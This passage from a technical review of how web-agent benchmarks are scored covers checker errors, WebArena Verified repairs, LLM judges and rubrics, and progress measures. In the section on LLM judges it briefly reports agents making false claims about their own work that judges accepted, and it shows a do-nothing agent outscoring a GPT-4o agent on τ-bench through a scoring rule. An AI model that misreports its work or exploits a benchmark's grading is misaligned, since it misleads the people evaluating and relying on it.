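| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The checkers got 23 of the 150 verdicts wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of those runs, the agent had done the task and the checker rejected it. In the other seven, the agent had no fair chance of completing the task. Agents doing AssistantBench's tasks on the live web ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work, and one OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

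All five of WebArena's errors came from matching text. In one, the agent had correctly picked out the five posts that recommended a single book from among the top ten posts in a books forum, but the checker marked its answer wrong. WorkArena's checkers mostly inspect the records and fields that the agent was supposed to change, and the reviewers found no errors in their 24 verdicts. If the two benchmarks' checkers were equally reliable, a split of five to none would occur only about 2% of the time.

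The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. With samples this small, the share of wrong verdicts could plausibly be from 10% to 42% on WebArena and as high as 14% on WorkArena. OSWorld's checkers also inspect the final state, yet they rejected eight valid solutions that their designers hadn't anticipated. WorkArena's checkers may make fewer mistakes because its tasks often specify exactly what to enter in each field.

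The labels also involve judgment. Across the 104 runs that all four reviewers labelled, the share of verdicts each considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Those runs were harder than average because they included every disagreement between the models. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

WebArena's 5 in 23 is a share of recorded failures, so it can't go straight into the formula as b, which is a share of true successes. Let r be the recorded success rate and m the share of recorded failures that were really successes. If there are no false positives, then

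s = r + (1 − r)m  and  b = (1 − r)m / s

The same m (the share of recorded failures that were really successes) can go with very different values of b (the share of real successes that the checker missed). If m is 10%, an agent with a recorded success rate of 30% really succeeded on 37% of the tasks, so the checker missed 19% of its successes. An agent with a recorded rate of 80% really succeeded on 82%, so the checker missed only 2.4% of its successes.

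### Failed runs that pass

Dong and colleagues didn't review any recorded successes, so their audit can't show how often checkers pass failed runs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues looked for such errors and estimate that WebArena overstates performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, because its text matching accepts replies that add irrelevant material to the right answer and nobody had validated its fuzzy matching well enough. Because 36 of WebArena's 812 tasks are impossible, an agent that always returned an empty reply could score up to 4.4%.

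The effect is much larger on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to serve customers. About 38% of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and an agent passes them if it leaves the data unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, beating an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The GPT-4o agent had to look up information and interpret ticket rules to earn its points, so the do-nothing agent ranks higher only because of the scoring rule.

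On WebArena, false positives and false negatives partly cancel out in the overall score, but they affect different runs. An agent that adds unnecessary details to its answers may wrongly pass required-text checks and wrongly fail exact-match checks. The mix of tasks determines whether its score is too high or too low.

### Repairs to all 812 tasks

El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025), in *WebArena Verified*, reviewed every WebArena task and corrected its instruction, reference answer or checker where necessary. They kept the original websites, but the agent now returns a structured record instead of a sentence. The record contains the type of work the agent did (retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page), a status and any data it found. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes how the new checkers work.

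| Weakness in WebArena | Repair |
|---|---|
| A right answer in an unexpected format fails | The checker converts dates, currency amounts, web addresses and other common types to a standard form before comparing them |
| A right answer buried among wrong ones passes | The checker compares the whole set of returned data with the reference |
| An agent that reaches the right page but doesn't retrieve the answer passes | The agent must also report the right type of work |
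| An empty reply passes an impossible task | The agent must report a status, such as "not found" or "permission denied" |
| A check that depends on the page's layout stops working when the layout changes | The checker reads a log of the browser's requests to the website |

For example, one task asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. An agent that writes "Jan", "Feb" and "March" passes, because the checker converts them to full month names in lower case before it compares the counts.

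Because the checker needs only the request log and the agent's answer, researchers can regrade old runs whenever someone corrects a rule, without paying to rerun the agents. Each result also records which version of the checkers and tasks produced it, so readers can tell whether two scores followed the same rules.

El Hattami and colleagues report that the repairs reduced false negatives by about 11% for the one baseline agent they tested. Results from one agent can't show whether the repairs help some agents more than others, which could change their ranking.

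With the new format, an agent can also fail by finding the right data but returning an invalid record. ServiceNow argues that modern models rarely make this mistake. That is probably true of the leading ones, but a comparison that includes small models should report how many runs failed for this reason alone. Even after the repairs, Kim and colleagues could use only 789 of the 812 tasks, because they couldn't download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 require.

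### The two sizes of the Hard subset

WebArena Verified also has a smaller set of difficult tasks, called Hard, but sources differ on its size. The abstract of *WebArena Verified* gives 137 tasks and a cost reduction of 83%, which matches the drop from 812 tasks to 137. ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* documentation and its released software package, *WebArena-Verified* (2026), both give 258.

The larger number, 258, is correct for the current release. The documentation lists 55 tasks from the online store's back office, 57 from GitLab, 42 from the forum, 56 from the shop and 48 that involve more than one site. The abstract probably describes an earlier version. With 258 tasks, the reduction is 68% instead of 83%, and a score on "Hard" is difficult to interpret without the number of tasks.

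The subset's name also slightly overstates its difficulty. ServiceNow estimated each task's difficulty from the runs of eight agents and limited how many tasks could come from each category, to keep the set varied. Only 48.1% of the tasks in the subset have a predicted success rate of 20% or less, which is ServiceNow's threshold for a hard task.

### The successes GPT 5.5 didn't get credit for

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the rule-based checker missed a success by a recent model, GPT 5.5, on WebArena-Lite, a 165-task subset of WebArena. The model attempted every task once in each of four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without Guide Text.

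Guide Text is written advice based on earlier procedures for the same kind of task. For a question about the best-selling products in January 2023, the steps are to open the bestsellers report, set the period to "month", enter the dates, run the report and check that it has three rows. The guide isn't supposed to contain the answer. In all four settings the agent also had a memory module, which compared each action's result with its purpose and kept notes for the next step.

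After the original WebArena checkers graded the runs, people reviewed every recorded failure. They changed a verdict only if the website's state, the screenshots or the final answer showed that the agent had met the request. They accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra text and a different order where the task hadn't specified one, but not half-finished forms or claims supported only by the agent's notes.

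| Step limit | Guide Text | Passes, original checkers | Passes after review | Recovered | Share of successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 49 | 58 | 9 | 15.5% |
| 15 | Yes | 49 | 61 | 12 | 19.7% |
| 25 | No | 43 | 57 | 14 | 24.6% |
| 25 | Yes | 51 | 63 | 12 | 19.0% |

The review raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The last column is b from the formula, assuming that the checkers never passed a run that had actually failed. Gan and colleagues couldn't test that assumption because they reviewed only runs that the checkers had marked as failures.

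About 10% of GPT 5.5's recorded failures were really successes. That is less than half the share that Dong and colleagues found on WebArena, but their sample of 23 is too small to conclude much from the difference.

Some verdicts are hard to classify. On one task, GPT 5.5 worked out the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport by its fourth step, but then issued several invalid final actions, and the harness recorded an execution error. The agent had found the answer, but a user who depends on the harness might never have received it.

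### A guide worth 0, 3, 6 or 8 tasks

Guide Text shows how checker errors can change the result of an experiment. The model, the tasks and the guide are the same throughout this table, which gives the number of tasks completed without and with the guide:

| | 15 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original checkers | 49 → 49 (no gain) | 43 → 51 (+8) |
| After human review | 58 → 61 (+3) | 57 → 63 (+6) |

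With the original checkers, a team would have concluded that the guide was useless if it used 15 steps, but would have reported a gain of 4.8 points if it used 25. After the review, the gain is three tasks at 15 steps and six at 25, and neither is statistically significant.

At 15 steps, the agent completed three more tasks with the guide than without it, but the measured gain was zero because the checkers missed 12 successes with the guide and 9 without it. At 25 steps, they missed 12 with the guide and 14 without it, which turned a gain of six into eight. These differences of two or three missed successes could easily be chance, but they were enough to change the measured benefit because the benefit was so small.

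Checker errors also distort the measured effect of the step limit. Without the guide, the original checkers recorded six fewer successes at 25 steps than at 15, which made the extra steps look harmful. After the review, the difference was only one task.

The reviewed figures are better evidence of what the agent achieved, but they have problems. The review tool showed a task's different settings on one page, so reviewers may have known which runs had used the guide. One guide revealed an intermediate answer, and at least one task may have started with changes left over from an earlier run. The reviewed gains of three and six are compatible, since a guide may help more when the agent has more steps in which to follow it.

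### Correcting one side of a comparison

Reviewing only one agent's failures can make a comparison worse than leaving all the errors in. Gan and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5 9B, a much smaller model, but caution that they didn't review its failures. With the memory module, a 25-step limit and no guide, the original checkers gave GPT 5.5 a lead of 43 tasks to 31. Comparing GPT 5.5's reviewed score of 57 with Qwen's unreviewed 31 would raise the lead from 12 tasks to 26. If the checkers missed the same share of Qwen's successes as of GPT 5.5's, Qwen completed about 41 tasks, and the true lead is about 16.

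Developers who repair a benchmark while testing their own agent can create a similar imbalance. *Surfer 2* corrected 71 WebArena tasks with faulty labels and replaced text matching with model judges. Both changes are sensible, and the judges are stricter than the old checkers when an answer contains the required text among wrong information. But the resulting scores aren't comparable with scores under the original rules. Developers also have more reason to investigate their own agent's failures than its undeserved passes or a rival's failures, so even honest corrections may favour their agent.

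None of the three audits measured the checkers' error rates separately for competing models on WebArena, so they don't show whether checker errors reversed any published ranking. To find out, researchers would need to review both passes and failures from each model, preferably without knowing which model produced each run.

*AgentOccam* (2024) shows a fairer way to correct faulty checkers. The team fixed errors in WebArena's checkers, then ran its own agent and two earlier ones with the same GPT-4 Turbo model on the same websites. Its agent scored 43.1%, against 33.3% for the better of the two earlier agents, and came first under both the original and the corrected checkers. The team also compared its agent with the published scores of two newer rivals, 35.5% and 37.2%, but couldn't regrade the rivals' runs because the developers hadn't released those runs.

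## Can a language-model judge or a rubric settle who succeeded?

Language-model judges and rubrics can usually distinguish a strong agent from a weak one, but they can't settle which of two closely matched agents is better unless people have checked the verdicts on both. On Odysseys, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 3.5 points when the judge gives each run one overall verdict, but trails by 2.5 points when the judge checks each requirement separately. People have checked those verdicts only for a third model, Opus 4.6.

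### What a judge reads

A language-model judge receives the task, some record of the run and instructions for grading. It outputs written reasoning, followed by "success" or "failure". It doesn't need a rule written for each task, so it can grade runs on live websites.

A long run can produce more than 100 screenshots, so whoever designs the judge has to choose what to include. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compare their own judge, the Universal Verifier, with two older ones:

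| Judge | Screenshots | Agent's actions | Agent's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | All, or the last 30 of a long run | No | Yes |
| WebJudge | Those it rates most relevant to the task | Yes | No |
| Universal Verifier | Those most relevant to each requirement | Yes | Yes |

A judge can make mistakes whether or not it sees the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues found that agents often made false claims in their final answers and that WebVoyager's judge accepted those claims, so the team left the answer out of WebJudge's input. But a judge that doesn't see the answer may miss the error when an agent finds the right price and then reports a different one.

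A language-model judge can agree with people more often when it sees fewer, sharper screenshots. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5-mini judge either 16 fairly sharp screenshots per run or, for about the same cost, 192 very small ones. The judge matched people's verdicts 91.2% of the time with the 16 and 86.6% with the 192.

### Precision, recall and kappa

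Suppose that people and a judge both grade the same 100 runs:

| | People: success | People: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 34 | 11 | 45 |
| Judge: failure | 6 | 49 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the judge's passes that people accept, here 34/45, or 76%. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge passes, here 34/40, or 85%. The two graders agree on 83 runs, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

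κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.83. The expected agreement, pₑ, is what two graders with these pass rates would reach if their verdicts were unrelated: 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.51. Kappa is therefore 0.32/0.49, or about 0.65. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly all the runs have the same outcome. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports that its checkers agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of one set of 768 runs. The judge rejected only 11 of those runs, so a checker that passed everything would have agreed 98.6% of the time, with a kappa of zero. The real checkers did much better than that, but their ability to recognise failures was tested on only 11 runs.

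A judge's precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the judge in the example kept the same error rates but graded an agent that succeeded in 80 of 100 runs, its precision would rise from 76% to about 95%, because there would be fewer failed runs for it to pass by mistake. A judge's precision on the weak agents of 2025 is therefore a poor guide to its precision on the much stronger agents of 2026.

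### Twelve judges against expert labels

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, including WebArena and WorkArena. Six experts labelled the runs. On a subset that two of them labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time, so even a very good judge would probably disagree with the labels sometimes.

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. The most precise was GPT-4o given the final page's accessibility tree, with 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. The least precise scored 52.5%. The benchmarks' own checkers had 83.8% precision but 55.9% recall, so they missed 44% of the runs that the experts counted as successes.

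That is far more than the 16% to 25% of successes that checkers missed in the review of GPT 5.5's runs. The sampling may explain part of the difference. Lù and colleagues took up to eight WebArena tasks for each combination of website and type of check, which gives rarer combinations more weight than they have in the full benchmark.

Xue and colleagues later ran WebJudge on the same runs. The table shows the success rates on WebArena according to each grader. The last two columns show the share of real successes that grader missed and the share of real failures it passed, calculated from the published percentages for all four models combined.

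| Grader | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.3 | Successes missed | Failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 55.1 | 42.3 | 33.3 | 22.4 | | |
| WebArena's checkers | 30.8 | 25.6 | 29.5 | 18.4 | 46% | 9% |
| GPT-4o judge, with tree | 64.1 | 50.0 | 52.6 | 27.6 | 11% | 24% |
| WebJudge, using GPT-4o | 52.6 | 46.2 | 44.9 | 30.3 | 18% | 19% |
| WebJudge, using o4-mini | 33.3 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 14.5 | 42% | 8% |

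GPT-4o finished 9 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL when experts scored the runs, but 3.9 points behind under the checkers and 2.6 points behind under the GPT-4o judge. The checkers were far too strict and the judge was too lenient, yet both reversed the experts' ranking. The judge credited GPT-4o with 39 successes, compared with the experts' 33, and Qwen with 41, compared with their 26. Bias towards its own model can't explain the judge's reversal, because its errors helped Qwen more.

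With either underlying model, WebJudge ranks the agents in the same order as the experts, but the gaps between them differ. Claude's lead over GPT-4o is 12.8 points according to the experts, 6.4 with one version of WebJudge and 1.2 with the other. With only 78 tasks, rerunning the agents could change all these figures. But the graders assessed the same runs, so the differences between the rows come from grading alone.

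Lù and colleagues examined a GPT-4o judge's mistakes and found that it often accepted the agent's account of its own work. In one run, the user asked the Qwen agent to open the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the judge passed the agent even though it had only added the box to the cart.

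### WebJudge and a five-point lead

WebJudge's overall agreement with people on Online-Mind2Web, about 85%, hides differences between agents. Using o4-mini, it agreed with people on 89.3% of the runs by Browser Use and 82.3% of those by Claude 3.7's computer-use agent. Its errors also hurt the two leading agents unequally:

| Grader | Claude 3.7 | OpenAI Operator | Operator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
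| People | 56.3 | 61.3 | 5.0 |
| WebJudge, using GPT-4o | 59.7 | 71.8 | 12.1 |
| WebJudge, using o4-mini | 47.3 | 58.3 | 11.0 |
| WebJudge-7B | 48.7 | 59.0 | 10.3 |

WebJudge-7B uses a small model trained to pick the screenshots. All three versions rank the agents in the right order but at least double the lead. A lead of 5 points on 300 tasks could easily be chance, whereas 12 points would look like a clear win.

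The order of the four weaker agents, which human raters scored within 2.7 points of one another, depends on which model WebJudge uses. Browser Use ranks second of the four in the human scores, but first with GPT-4o, third with o4-mini and last with WebJudge-7B. Xue and colleagues say that WebJudge's rankings closely match the human ones, which is fair for the gap between the two leading agents and the rest, but not for the order among these four.

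### Newer judges and how they use rubrics

More recent judges appear to make fewer mistakes. Rosset and colleagues report that the Universal Verifier passed almost no failed runs, while WebJudge passed at least 22% of them and WebVoyager's judge at least 45%. The Universal Verifier agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. It uses GPT-5.2, while the published versions of the other two use o4-mini and GPT-4o, so these figures alone don't show how much of the improvement comes from its design. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, reports a kappa of 0.89 for agreement between its judge and people on the individual requirements of 100 runs.

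Both of these judges use a rubric, a list of separate requirements for the task. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics produced about half of their judge's improvement during development. Models that write rubrics often invent requirements the user never stated. They also write requirements that depend on one another, so an agent that chooses the wrong product loses points again for its price and colour. If a model writes the rubric while it reads the run, it tends to fit the requirements to what the agent did. The Universal Verifier therefore writes its rubric from the task alone. It also marks some requirements as conditional. For example, if the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are no organic ones, only one of the two requirements should count.

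Even with a rubric, someone has to decide what the user would accept. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for adding a warranty to their order. A stricter team could reasonably count both as failures.

### One verdict or six

Odysseys tasks are long, with an average of 6.1 requirements each, and Jang and colleagues tested whether a judge does better by checking these separately. For each requirement, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite received every screenshot, the list of actions and a description of how to verify that one item. For comparison, they also had a judge give one overall verdict per run, using WebJudge's method. People then labelled 120 of Opus 4.6's runs:

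| Method | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 84.2% | 69.6% | 0.508 |
| Each requirement on its own | 93.9% | 96.0% | 0.788 |
| Success only if all requirements are met | 90.1% | 97.0% | 0.849 |

The overall judge missed about 30% of the successes, and the rubric judge missed 3%. The rubric judge did better than its results on single items would suggest. If it recognised each met requirement 96% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass a perfect run with six requirements only 78% of the time. Its mistakes must have been mostly in runs that failed for some other reason.

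The comparison probably favours the rubric, because the people also worked through it item by item and so applied the same definition of success as the rubric judge. The overall judge had to form its own definition from the task. A kappa of 0.849 is good evidence that the rubric judge applies the rubric as a person would, but weaker evidence that the rubric describes what the user wanted.

### Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 change places

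The choice of method changes the ranking of two leading models. The scores are percentages of the 200 tasks.

| Model | One overall verdict | All requirements met | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 37.0 | 44.5 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.5 | 33.5 | +12.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0 | 31.0 | +6.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 18.0 | 13.5 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.5 | 10.5 | −5.0 |

Sonnet leads GPT-5.4 by 50 tasks to 43 with the overall verdict but trails by 62 to 67 with the rubric. On 200 tasks, that moves Sonnet from 3.5 percentage points ahead to 2.5 behind, a change of 6.0 points. Chance could produce either lead with this many tasks, so the safest reading is a tie under both methods. But the model in second place on a leaderboard would depend on the method.

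The overall judge also narrows the gap between strong and weak models. Opus leads GPT-5.4-mini by 34.0 points with the rubric but by 21.5 with the overall verdict. If the rubric verdicts are right, the overall judge must have passed at least ten of GPT-5.4-mini's failed runs and rejected many of Opus's successes.

Jang and colleagues don't explain why GPT-5.4 gains twice as much from the rubric as Sonnet. One possibility is that GPT-5.4 often sends several actions at once, which leaves fewer screenshots of the stages in between. A judge that looks for proof of each stage would then find less of it. Another is that GPT-5.4 itself drafted most of the tasks and rubrics, and might be better at meeting requirements that it would think of. (People reviewed every item, which should limit this.)

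The rubric's better agreement with people is not enough reason to accept its ranking, because all 120 labelled runs were by Opus and nobody has tested whether the judge is equally accurate on the other two models. About one in ten of the passes the judge gave Opus was wrong. At the same error rate, about 60 of GPT-5.4's 67 passes would be real. If 98% of Sonnet's passes were real, Sonnet would have about 61, and GPT-5.4 would no longer lead. Labelling runs by GPT-5.4 and Sonnet would show whether the judge's accuracy differs between them.

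### Errors that follow the agent

There is good evidence from other kinds of agent that a judge's accuracy depends on the agent it grades. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with software test results for coding agents and with the final state of the database for customer-service agents. In all seven combinations of judge and benchmark in the main analysis, the judge's error rate depended on the agent, even after Li accounted for differences between tasks. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents because it penalised a habit that did not affect the benchmark's score.

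Measuring the judge's errors on one agent and using them to correct the next agent's scores can make comparisons less accurate. When Li did this with successive versions of coding agents, the average error in the comparisons rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. A fallible judge generally shrinks the gaps between agents' scores. The correction undoes this, but it also magnifies any difference between the judge's error rates for the two agents. So it isn't safe to use Opus's 120 labelled runs to correct the scores of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet.

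### Five judges and 71 corrected tasks

*Surfer 2* replaced WebArena's text matching with a vote by five GPT-4.1 judges and corrected the 71 faulty tasks. Its agent scored 69.6% under these rules and 67.4% with the judges but without the corrections, so the corrections added 2.2 points, or about 18 tasks.

This experiment measures the effect of the corrections but not of the judges, because the team didn't report a score with WebArena's original text matching. The team notes that 67.4% still beats the previous best result, but the earlier systems didn't have these five judges.

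Voting helps with random errors. If each judge were wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority of five would be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But five copies of GPT-4.1 with the same prompt are likely to misunderstand the same answers, and voting doesn't correct errors they all make. The team estimates that model-based grading has an error rate of 5% to 10%, which is several times the effect of its corrections.

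### Changing the judge

Judges are most useful where valid answers vary, because they can accept wording that an exact match would reject. They also agree with one another fairly well. In *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests research agents, DeepSeek and Qwen judges gave the same verdict on 92.8% of 9,874 checklist items, a kappa of about 0.72.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that either is right, and judges can differ in strictness. In *ARE-bench*, the Qwen judge passed 648 items that the DeepSeek judge failed, while the DeepSeek judge passed only 67 that the Qwen judge failed. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) found similar differences in how generously judges score workplace agents, and warns against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard.

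A stricter judge does little harm to a ranking if it is equally strict with every model. Researchers often test this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. In *ARE-bench*, the correlation between the rankings by the DeepSeek and Qwen judges was 0.964. With seven models, this means exactly one pair of neighbours changed places. That is excellent agreement for a general picture of the field, but it doesn't settle which model in that pair is better.

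Rankings of web agents can depend on which model judges them. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) had a second judge model grade the reasoning of eight models. The correlation between the two judges' rankings was 0.92 on forum tasks, 0.68 on Wikipedia tasks and 0.62 on shopping tasks, where the right decision often involved a trade-off. Each figure is the higher of two attempts, so typical agreement is probably somewhat lower.

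Wang and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind, testing 30 combinations of judging method and model on 931 labelled runs by phone agents. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and poor judges moved some agents by as many as 13 places in the ranking of 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. The most accurate judge nearly reproduced the ranking based on people's labels, with a correlation of 0.97. On runs that most of the methods got wrong, GPT-5-mini mainly rejected successful runs, while Qwen2.5-VL mainly accepted failed ones.

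They also found that a judge's overall accuracy and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, were good guides to whether it would rank agents correctly, but its precision was not. Precision matters more when developers use a judge to select successful runs for training, because each failed run that the judge passes teaches the agent a mistake. A judge chosen for training may therefore be unsuitable for a leaderboard.

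A more capable judge may not help with close comparisons. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were no better than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 at ranking the top agents, which were nearly equal.

For such agents, Li recommends labelling a sample of current runs from both on the same tasks. The judge's verdicts can then supplement the labels, but they don't save much work. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge narrowed the uncertainty range for the gap between the agents by only 5%.

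## What does a single pass or fail at the end conceal?

A single pass or fail conceals how much of a task the agent did and where it went wrong. In one experiment, three agents each completed between 34% and 37% of the tasks, but one was better at finding the right item and another at acting on it. Measures of progress can show such differences, which is useful for improving or training agents. They are a poor substitute for the success rate, though, because an order that is 80% complete has not been placed.

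### One bit for a whole run

A terminal reward has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information about a run, whether the agent took three actions or a hundred. It carries less when the result is easy to predict. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the average information in one result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass or fail result carries on average 0.88 bits of information when an agent's success rate is 30%, and 0.29 bits when it is 5%. We therefore learn little about a weak agent from very hard tasks, because it fails nearly all of them.

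*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on a messaging site in which agents had to find a message from Finley Clark and react to it with a fire emoji. One agent, Fara, never found the message. Another, GUI-Owl, opened the right conversation but added the wrong emoji. Both scored zero, although Fara needed to search better and GUI-Owl went wrong only at the end.

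### Two agents that pass 30% of tasks

Suppose agents A and B each pass 30 of 100 tasks. On the 70 tasks each fails, A meets 80% of the subgoals on average and B meets 35%. Over all 100 tasks, A's average progress is 0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 80% = 86%.

| Measure | A | B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 30% | 30% | Either agent |
| Subgoals met on failed tasks | 80% | 35% | A |
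| Subgoals met on all tasks | 86% | 54.5% | A |

Someone who wants to hand over a task and never look at it again should treat the agents as equal and choose the cheaper one. Someone willing to finish the work by hand should probably prefer A, provided it's easy to see which part is missing. (A nearly complete order with the wrong address might take longer to fix than one the agent never started.)

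The difference would also help a developer. A's failures may share a mistake near the end, such as not pressing "Save". If fixing it turned half of the failures into successes, A would complete 65% of the tasks. B goes wrong earlier, so the same fix would probably help it little.

### Finishing without knowing it

An agent can complete a task without being able to tell that it has, because the checker may have access to parts of the site that the agent can't see. *WebOperator* (2025), which describes an agent that searches among possible actions, gives database entries and browser cookies as examples. Drouin and colleagues designed WorkArena so that the agent uses the ordinary pages while the checker also queries the database. If the agent submits a form and the page shows no confirmation, the checker can find the new record, but the agent has to guess whether the submission worked.

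The stopping rule determines whether an agent needs to recognise that it has finished. BrowserGym, as Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe it, checks the task after every action and can end the run as soon as it finds the task complete, so an agent can pass without declaring that it has finished. In the loop that Enomoto and colleagues formalise, only the agent or the step limit can end the run, so an agent that doesn't recognise its success could submit the form again or undo its work.

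Agents sometimes stop too early and sometimes fail to stop. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) tested desktop agents for blind users. One agent that had to save a Word file as a PDF opened the export option and chose PDF, but never clicked the final "Save" button. In an Excel task, an agent created the sheet the user wanted and then kept adding more. These two mistakes accounted for 17.6% of GPT-5's partly completed attempts.

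Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, measured this skill separately. Their benchmark, VIGIL, has 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as turning on a lamp. One score records whether the agent achieved the required state, and the other also requires a correct final report. Four of the 20 models did as follows, in percent:

| Model | State achieved | State achieved and correctly reported |
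|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking version | 30.7 | 26.4 |

Doubao and InternVL are equally good at the physical tasks, but their final scores differ by almost 20 points, largely because InternVL often kept going until it ran out of steps. The thinking version of Qwen achieves the required state less often than the other version, but its final score is higher because it reports that state much more reliably. These agents saw only camera images and received no message about whether an action had worked. The gaps may well be smaller on the web, where a successful click usually changes the page.

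Recent models still differ in how often they correctly judge, at the end of a run, whether they succeeded. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a robotics benchmark, GPT-6 Astra did so more often than Claude Opus 5.

### WebStep and three agents with similar scores

Chung and colleagues built WebStep, a benchmark that records an agent's progress through each of 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted websites. Each site is built on a model of its meaningful states. A state includes the agent's position, such as the current page and filters, and the facts the agent has uncovered, such as a product's price. When the agent clicks or types, the model computes the next state and the site redraws the page from it. The record is therefore exact, and nobody has to label the runs by hand.

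Every task has exactly one correct target, and many have distractors that look the same in a list of results and differ only on their own pages, for example in the seller. Chung and colleagues count exploration as successful if the target's page was the last item page the agent opened before it first tried to complete the task. Execution is the share of those runs that then succeeded. Coverage is the share of relevant facts the agent saw. The OpenAI agent used GPT-5.4 and the Claude agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

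| Agent | Final success (%) | Exploration (%) | Execution (%) | Coverage (%) | Browser actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7 | 47.3 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4 | 43.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1 | 49.2 | 73.9 | 80.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2 | 66.3 | 86.7 | 89.1 | 22.1 |
| OpenAI | 82.7 | 89.4 | 92.4 | 96.8 | 19.7 |
| Claude | 85.3 | 91.0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 14.3 |

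A model's final success rate is roughly its exploration rate (how often it finds the target) multiplied by its execution rate (how often it finishes the task once it has). UI-TARS found the target 5.9 points more often than GUI-Owl, but its execution rate was 4.7 points lower. The exploration gap is well beyond chance, and the execution gap is a little over two standard errors. But UI-TARS found the target on about 106 more tasks, and if those were harder to finish, they could explain the execution gap without UI-TARS being worse at execution.

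The breakdown also shows that developers of the three small agents have more to gain from better searching than from better finishing. All three agents failed to find the target on more than half of the tasks. If UI-TARS could finish tasks as well as GUI-Owl does, its success rate would rise only to about 39%. The final score also doesn't show that Fara took about half as many actions as UI-TARS to come within 1.4 points of it.

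To see where runs went wrong, the team compared failed and successful runs on the same task and found the last state they shared. Agents most often left the successful path by opening the wrong item's page. Some acted too early, usually before they had looked at enough pages. Others kept going after the point where a successful run had finished. Opening item pages made up 64% of the OpenAI agent's extra actions, while navigation made up 48% of GUI-Owl's and Fara's.

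The team also checked which kinds of action from the shortest solution appeared in each agent's run. On the question-and-answer site, the Claude agent included the necessary navigation 30 points more often than the OpenAI agent, but opened item pages 6.7 points less often. An agent could score lower by taking a different valid route, so these figures can help identify skills to investigate but don't prove that a skill is weak.

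Differences between agents grew with the number of distractors. When the number rose from one to three, the OpenAI and Claude agents lost about 10% of their exploration success, while the other four lost between 26% and 49%. A benchmark with few distractors would make the six agents look more alike. WebStep's sites are also more predictable than live ones, with no delayed loading or changing content, so the agents might fail in other ways on the live web.

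### Progress after each step

WebArena's sites don't keep such a record, so Gan and colleagues had people work out progress from screenshots and the state of the site. They divided task i into mᵢ subgoals. Let zᵢₖₜ be 1 if the evidence shows that subgoal k is met after step t, and 0 if not. Progress, and its change at each step, are then

Pᵢ(t) = (zᵢ₁ₜ + zᵢ₂ₜ + …) / mᵢ  and  Δᵢ(t) = Pᵢ(t) − Pᵢ(t − 1)

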